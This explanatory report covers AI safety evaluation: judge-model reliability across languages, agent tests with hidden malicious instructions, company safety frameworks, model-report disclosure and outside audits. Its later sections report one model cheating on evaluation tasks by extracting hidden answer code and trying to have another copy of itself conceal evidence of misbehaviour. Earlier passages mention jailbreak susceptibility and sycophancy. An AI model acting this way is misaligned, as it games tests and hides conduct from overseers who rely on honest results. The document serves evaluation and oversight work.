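The judge's mistakes also changed the measured gap between the two models. On one set of 400 Japanese prompts, people rejected 81 of the first model's answers and 30 of the second's, while the judge rejected only 41 and 11. The first model therefore trailed the second by about 13 percentage points in the human ratings but by only 7.5 in the judge's. The true disagreement between people and the judge may be larger, because the people marking the answers could see the judge's verdicts and the name of the model.

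Translation created other problems. One prompt asked for help with copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Cantonese answers were marked in Canada, where the poem is no longer under copyright, so the prompt did not test misuse there. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats such cultural differences as a separate problem from language, since the same answer can be low-risk in one place and dangerous in another. Models also often replied in the wrong language. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English, so its Telugu score is weak evidence of how safely it writes Telugu.

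### Agents made marking harder

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. One part, led by Singapore, covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some were harmless but contained a hidden malicious instruction, and others were harmless but easy to carry out unsafely.

After the second exercise, the institutes used two judge models instead of one, recorded more about the quality of each answer, and kept the judges' verdicts off the main sheet that people used for marking. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one judge disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. These rates are higher than in the second exercise, but the models, tasks and risks had changed too.

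Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than people. In Farsi, one judge was mostly too lenient on fraud, but on leaks it was slightly more often too strict than too lenient. Testers therefore can't fix a judge's errors by adding or subtracting a constant.

The two agents passed 46% and 23% of tasks on average. These rates are hard to interpret because they mix safety with ability. Agents often failed harmless tasks because they couldn't use the tools, but an agent could pass a task with a hidden malicious instruction by failing to understand the instruction. One agent did 8 points better on leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team thought this was because the agent was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The French team recommended examining the pass rate for each kind of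 task separately.

### Changing one setting at a time

The other part of the third exercise provides the best evidence on how individual settings affect a score. The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on 40 tasks from the hacking benchmark Cybench and 79 from another, Intercode. They started with common settings, including ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens, then generally changed one setting at a time.

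The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no statistically significant effect overall. Agents often worked around a missing tool, for example by running Python from the command line. One model did worse at higher temperature settings, which make a model's output more random. Its average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures tested. The other model was barely affected, possibly because other settings already limited how random its output could be. Using the same temperature for every model may therefore put some at a disadvantage.

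Doubling the token budget to 5 million added almost no successes. AISI's later cyber tests showed that newer models gain much more from larger budgets.

The exercise also uncovered faults in the tasks. One Intercode prompt gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Stronger models could probably have found another way to solve those tasks. But institutes that run the same faulty task may agree on a score that is too low.

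### Two institutes build the same test separately

Korea and Singapore went further by building two versions of the same test. They published first results in January 2026 and a full account in June. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, such as handling a refund or booking a flight. The test checked whether agents would reveal passwords, customer records or internal notes while doing this work, with nobody attacking them.

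Each institute designed six scenarios, and both ran all 12 on the same three agents, ten times each. They shared the marking criteria and used the same model as the judge and the simulated user. But each wrote its own software and built its own tool environments. They also connected the simulated user differently and set different limits on run length.

The table shows how often each agent did a task both fully correctly and fully safely. Singapore excluded 17 runs that hit its limit, all on Korea's scenarios. The last column shows Singapore's results with those runs counted as failures.

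| Scenarios designed by | Agent | Korea's result | Singapore's result | Singapore's result, counting unfinished runs as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 15.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Singapore | B | 35.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Singapore | C | 26.7% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| Korea | A | 20.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 31.7% | 36.4% | 33.3% |
| Korea | C | 18.3% | 19.2% | 16.7% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built software. The table supports a more favourable reading, since five of the six pairs are within 5 points of each other and both institutes rank the agents in the same order on each set of scenarios. The exception is agent B on Singapore's scenarios, where the gap is 23 points, or about 2.6 standard errors, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. Both institutes found B fully safe, with no leaks,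 in at least 98% of those runs, so they disagreed about whether it did the work correctly.

The combined score hides other differences. On Korea's scenarios, Singapore found agent C fully correct in 65.4% of runs and Korea in 50.0%. Singapore's figure would have been 56.7% if it had counted its unfinished runs as failures, so more than half the gap came from the rule for counting unfinished runs. On one scenario about a late delivery, agent A met 43.3% of the safety criteria in Singapore's runs and 58.3% in Korea's.

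People also checked the judge's marks on a tenth of the runs. They agreed with it on 99.3% of individual criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures aren't directly comparable with the third exercise's, which counted whole tasks, where one disagreement can change the result. For whole runs, agreement in Singapore's sample was 91.7%, still higher than in the third exercise. The most likely reason is that the judge answered 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions written for each task, such as whether an email contained a password, instead of deciding whether the agent had behaved safely overall.

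### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a different kind of joint exercise in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results in August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies turned off some outside safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

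OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to expose invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. It also found that every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

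OpenAI warned that the comparisons were not exact, because each company had better access to its own models and knew them better. Anthropic cautioned that its tests relied on artificial situations, which may not show how models behave in ordinary use. The exercise could reveal problems that a developer's own tests had missed, but it could not measure how closely two testers agree, because the companies did not set out to run one common test.

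### Separating the set-up, the language and the judge

The exercises isolated the judge's effect more cleanly than any other. People and judge models marked the same answers, so differences in the tested model's behaviour can't explain their disagreements. But the human marks were an imperfect standard, because only one native speaker marked the Telugu answers in the second exercise and a Korean reviewer sometimes marked the same answer differently the second time. Some apparent judge errors are therefore disagreements that two people might also have had.

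The exercises partly separated the effects of the set-up. The cyber tests measured a few settings individually, on two models that are now old. Korea and Singapore measured the combined effect of building a test twice, but the two versions differed in tools, simulated users and limits all at once, so the results can't show which difference caused agent B's 23-point gap. To find out, the institutes would have to swap one component at a time. The findings matter for proposals that countries accept each other's test results, because a shared list of tasks and criteria did not always produce the same score.

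The effect of language is the hardest to separate from other causes. In the second exercise, Singapore kept the models, software and judge the same, but each new language also needed a new translation and different people to mark the answers. Vij and colleagues found that more than 80% of the differences between English and other languages came from what the model wrote, and the rest from how people judged it. The wording of the translations could still have caused some of the differences in what the model wrote.

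Culture can affect a comparison even when the translation is good. *Global MMLU*, a study of a general knowledge benchmark in 42 languages, found that the ranking of models changed when only culturally sensitive questions counted. An institute that wants to isolate the effect of language could translate questions whose answers are the same everywhere. To find out whether a model is safe in its own country, it needs questions written for that country, which makes its scores harder to compare with those of other institutes. Members of the International Network now agree that evaluations should consider languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

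## Company safety frameworks and how a test result becomes a decision

After a safety test, someone in the company has to decide whether the result should stop a release or add a safeguard. A safety framework is meant to settle part of that decision before the result comes in. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish their own frameworks. They agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them.

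METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts four later signatories and twelve companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, gives the same total after February 2026. Anthropic's framework has moved from version 2.2 to 3.4, which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and the company was rewriting it by August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

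No Chinese developer is on METR's list, although Zhipu AI signed the commitments in Seoul. The best-known Chinese framework comes from a research institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which published it in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. A model below the yellow lines can go into ordinary use. If a model crosses a yellow line, it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, the developer should suspend development or deployment.

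### The parts of a framework

A framework names the risk domains the company will test, such as biological weapons. It sets capability thresholds in each domain and describes when and how the company will test for them. It also lists the safeguards a model needs at each threshold, to protect the weights from theft and to limit what users can do. Most frameworks also cover when the company will stop, who oversees the process and how the company can amend the policy.

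METR found that all twelve policies had deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Only nine had capability thresholds, and eight had conditions for halting development.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the European Union's code of practice. METR does not claim that its thresholds are sufficient. In the template, the developer runs quick tests whenever it doubles a model's effective computing power, after each round of post-training, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. It makes a full assessment before release and, for its most capable models, usually every six months afterwards.

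One cyber threshold in the template is a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before developing a model that can do this, the company needs enough security to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Before releasing it, the company must check the identity of customers who want its advanced hacking abilities.

Few real thresholds are so exact. xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most companies describe in words what a dangerous model would enable someone to do. A numerical threshold means little without a fixed evaluation protocol, because the same model could exceed an eight-hour limit just by being given a larger token budget. A written description depends less on any one test, but the company has to decide what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help.

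### Six frameworks compared

The table draws on METR's comparison and on the companies' own documents. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft describe their policies as of December 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Company | Domains | Form of threshold | When tests are due | Models not yet released | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
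| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | Descriptive, with numbers for automated research | Risk report every 3–6 months, and extra analysis of significantly more capable models | Covered if they add significantly to the risks from misalignment or automated research | Binding only in two situations that depend on competitors |
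| OpenAI (version 2) | Biology and chemistry, cyber, AI self-improvement | Descriptive, at two levels (High and Critical) | Timing stated | Safeguards required during development at Critical | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient; at Critical, the same applies to development |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research, misalignment | Descriptive | Timing stated | Subject to conditions for halting development | Release and development |
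| Meta | Cyber, chemical and biological | Descriptive, based on what the model "uniquely" enables | Timing stated | Subject to conditions for halting development | Development stops at a critical risk that Meta can't mitigate |
| xAI | Malicious use (including CBRN and cyber), loss of control | Numerical | No timing stated | No condition for halting development | Release only |
| Microsoft | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Descriptive, at four levels | Timing stated | Subject to conditions for halting development | Release and development |

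Companies can make different decisions about the same test result simply because their frameworks set thresholds for different domains. A very strong result on hacking tests can cross a threshold at OpenAI, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no separate cyber threshold. Anthropic still tests and restricts its models' cyber abilities, but outside the policy's thresholds.

Coverage of models used only inside a company is also uneven. A rule that can halt development applies before release, but it may not cover a finished, unreleased model that staff use for months. Anthropic's rule is the most explicit of those in the table. Its risk reports must cover any unreleased model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, including any that does large-scale research with full autonomy. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model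 poses such risks, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Neither duty applies to an internal model that is more dangerous only in biology. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

### One biology result under three frameworks

Suppose a company runs a trial in which people with undergraduate science degrees try to write a workable protocol for producing a known, very dangerous virus. In the trial, 10% succeed using the tools available in 2021, 36% using AI models already on the market, and 40% using the company's new model. The new model's uplift is 30 percentage points compared with the 2021 tools but only 4 points compared with the models already on the market.

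Under OpenAI's framework, the model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give. An uplift of 30 points would probably meet that threshold. OpenAI would then need stronger security while developing the model, and could not release it until its safeguards had "sufficiently minimized" the risk.

Anthropic's lower biological threshold concerns significant help for people with basic technical training, and it includes no year or rival product for comparison. Anthropic would probably treat the threshold as crossed and apply what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters, vetted access for trusted users, red teaming, bug bounties and security controls. It expects these protections to be sufficient but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

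Meta asks how far its model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. If rival models count as alternatives, the new model adds only 4 points. One of Meta's scenarios also requires small groups with low or moderate skill to carry out complex laboratory work consistently, and a trial of written protocols can't show whether they could. Meta could reasonably conclude that the model is below its critical level, so its rule for stopping development would not apply.

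Much of the disagreement comes from the baseline each company uses to judge added risk. OpenAI uses 2021 as its baseline, so its threshold does not move when a competitor releases a dangerous model. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI. On the natural reading of Meta's wording, a competitor's dangerous release would make Meta's next model look less dangerous. Meta's approach measures how much one company adds to the risk, but if every developer used it, each could add a little and none would cross its threshold.

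The required actions also differ at the next level. Suppose later tests show that a well-funded team could use the model to develop a new and highly dangerous biological weapon without the rare specialists it would otherwise need. OpenAI would need sufficient safeguards during development, even if it never planned a release. Meta would stop development if the model reached Meta's critical level and the company could not mitigate the risk. Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, and would advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends that the whole industry go further, with safeguards and security that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat, but does not promise to do so alone.

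### Who decides, and what happened in 2026

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its safety policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a risk report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

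OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra. SecurityBuzz's *OpenAI Can't Rule Out Astra Has Reached Critical Cyber Capability* reports that OpenAI paused internal activities until it had added stronger safeguards. These included new monitoring, which Constantin reports added about 20% in computing overhead. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

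OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's broad release two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company limited access to its strongest cyber tools. The release did not break the framework, because a Critical rating requires safeguards but does not prohibit release. But OpenAI itself judged whether those safeguards were sufficient. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had in July disbanded its preparedness team, which does this work. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

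Anthropic's hardest case is its threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI to progress twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate achieved without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. At double speed, two years of normal progress happen in one. If normal progress multiplies effective computing power by 9 each year, the doubled rate multiplies it by 9², or 81.

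In August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example above, that factor would multiply effective computing power by about 76 instead of 81, a difference much too small to measure reliably. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

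On November 10, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.2 alone did not meet the threshold. Acting on a forecast makes sense here because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time the acceleration shows up in benchmarks. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Zinner notes that in the filing Anthropic did not identify the future models or say how much acceleration it expected, and that METR could not publish some of the forecasts it had seen.

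Crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to more work but does not automatically require a halt. The company plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its critical AI development, systematic alignment tests, and risk reports with outside review.

### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. The researchers published a score, quotations and their reasoning for each company on each criterion, 780 assessments in all.

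Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any framework on every criterion would score 54%. Its scores in the four areas would be 75%, 54%, 47% and 39%, which average 54%, so the areas appear to be weighted equally.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Plans for a loss of control over AI were also weak and often only listed research topics. Oversight was the easiest weakness to fix, since other industries already have working models for it, but seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior risk officer was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%.

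A careful company with a short policy could score below a careless one with a long policy, because this method rewards wording over practice. Stelling and colleagues concede that written commitments may not match what companies do, that they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. They reply that laws increasingly refer to these documents, including a Californian law that allows fines when a large developer violates its own framework. A regulator can't enforce a promise to do what is "appropriate", and outsiders can notice when a company weakens a written limit.

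Anthropic's experience supports the reply. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline and had left basic elicitation techniques out of some evaluations. If the policy had promised only "regular" testing, nobody could have identified a missed deadline. The scores are therefore useful for judging how far outsiders can hold a company to its commitments, but poor evidence of which company is safest.

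### How commitments have loosened

Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months. It publishes its amendments and the reasons for them, so its changes are easier to trace than most other companies'. The table lists the changes that reduced an earlier commitment.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Doubled the interval between full assessments to six months and dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin | Teams were rushing tests, and the science could not support an exact margin |
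| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define tests for the next safety level before reaching it | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from those its ASL-3 security must stop | Jailbreaks were a likelier route to misuse than theft by the few employees able to steal a model |
| February 2026 | Stopped promising to bring its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its rivals do | A careful company that paused alone could leave the least careful ones to set the pace |
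| July 2026 | Reduced the guaranteed readership of unredacted risk reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees | Some material was too sensitive to share widely as the company grew |

The February 2026 rewrite was the most important. The 2024 version committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now promises to delay development for safety in only two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause.

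*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause even if others did not. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep, but thinks the value of the change depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

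A pause by one company might do little to reduce the total risk, but a promise that depends on rivals gives outsiders much less to enforce, especially when the company itself judges what its rivals are doing. Anthropic has partly made up for this with a public roadmap of goals, which it describes as targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method at least as good at finding jailbreaks for biological and chemical misuse as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by its own assessment, the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

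A year earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust some of its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

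A company can also be more cautious than its framework requires. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company's next model was delayed by six weeks, to January, and that more than 100 employees moved to safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls the measures voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time.

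## What companies disclose and what outside auditors can check

Anthropic itself judged that Mythos 5.2 alone was below its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI itself judged that Astra's safeguards were sufficient. Outsiders who want to check such judgements can read what the company publishes, mainly in its model report, but the report may lack the details a critic would need. They can see more if they persuade the company to let them examine the evidence, though the company largely sets the terms.

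### What a model report should contain

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its model o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, using a format in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which built the test, later ran both models in a harder format that requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's scores could easily have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended one. But as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti explain in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), readers had no warning that the easier format might hide a difference between the models.

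In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist for such reports after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability.

| Subject | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat | The danger the test relates to, the results that would confirm or rule it out, and a sample question with an answer |
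| Test and marking | The number and type of questions, who or what marked the answers, and how well markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques used to bring out its ability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the testers recruited the people, or another comparison and the reason for it |
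| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have proved it wrong, forecasts, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreements |

The time allowed for interpretation matters because a team that gets its results the night before a release has little chance to act on them. The checklist covers only how well a developer describes a test, so a badly designed test could still earn full marks. If a detail is hazardous, McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to leave it out of the report, show it to an independent body such as a government institute, and include that body's statement.

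Reed and colleagues applied the checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed at the time. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. Because the companies left out different things, between them they at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria, so each could have improved its report a good deal by copying the others.

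None of the three reports gave a sample question, full details of elicitation, or specific results that would have proved its conclusions wrong. Anthropic's report included a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge, but without an example, readers could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. That is more worrying than a modest gain over the previous Gemini, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.

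All three researchers had helped write the checklist, and applying it required judgement. Two people independently scored most of the tests, and the team invited the companies to object before publication. The reports predate the checklist, so these scores are a poor guide to what companies disclose now.

Some omissions are sensible. In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the results, but not enough to help with an attack. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more, under controls. Developers may need full details of a weakness to fix it. An evaluator who can't publish questions about weapons can still explain how the questions were written and checked, and perhaps provide made-up examples.

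Under the Canadian guidance, evaluators should also disclose their ties to the developer and give confidence intervals for almost every result. They should keep a large share of their questions unpublished to limit contamination, because developers could train on similar questions generated from the published ones.

### Grading companies from public evidence

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares whole companies rather than individual tests. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, from public documents and a survey of the nine companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six domains covering 37 indicators, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual grades confidential.

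The table shows the overall results and three of the six domains. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
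| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Companies scored lowest on existential safety, where the best grade was D+. The Future of Life Institute also found that companies' published safety frameworks had become fuller but sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

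Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02 points. If all seven experts count equally, one expert marking OpenAI one step higher in every domain would have raised its score by about 0.04, enough for a C+. Readers also can't tell whether the experts agreed, since a C could be the average of seven Cs or of some Bs and some Ds.

The method also favours companies that disclose more. Information sharing accounts for 10 of the 37 indicators, and the experts can grade the rest only on evidence they have seen. The grades, like SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, are therefore better evidence of public accountability than of safety.

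The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the grades, is not neutral about AI policy. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and one of its seven experts leads Encode, a group that also campaigns on AI policy. Readers can check the indicators and evidence in the full report, which reduces this problem, but they can't check how each expert got from the evidence to a grade. These weaknesses could explain the order of companies within the top three or the bottom five much more easily than the large gap between the two groups.

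### What each kind of access can show

What an outside tester can establish depends on what the company lets them use and see.

| Access | What testers can do | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Ask questions and try attacks as any customer could | A particular attack or failure is possible |
| A version without safeguards | Measure ability without refusals | The model can do at least this much |
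| Written reasoning and internal states | Look for cheating or signs that the model recognised the test | A score or a well-behaved run is what it appears to be |
| Staff, documents and internal data | Interview employees, check records and study how the company uses its models | The company does what it claims, or a trend inside it is real |

A customer can prove that a safeguard fails by getting past it, but can't show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because refusals may hide that ability. Downloadable models are an exception because anyone with enough computing power can try to remove their safeguards and can study their internal states, the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2025 tests of DeepSeek and Qwen models in which the developers weren't involved.

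Auditors may get an unclear result even when they can test a version without safeguards. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without safeguards, the model's unedited written reasoning, advice on setting up the test software and answers to a questionnaire. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

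METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depended on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours, discarding them gave 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

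OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. The inference is weaker for a model that hides its behaviour well. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

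Access may also be less useful than it sounds. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap, so they can't run large tests.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At Level 2, auditors must have more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for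 the most advanced developers.

Audits at Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. At lower levels, an audit's conclusion depends at least partly on the company's honesty, and a reader who sees only the word "audited" would not know this.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to look beyond released products. A company could pass every test of its public model and still have poor protection against theft, or run a more dangerous model internally. They want each finding to expire when its assumptions no longer hold, for example after the company updates the model or its safeguards.

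### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic shows what access to staff and internal data can add. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

METR's assessment of Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed benchmark results, staff surveys, and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams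 Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast on an index of benchmark scores after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level.

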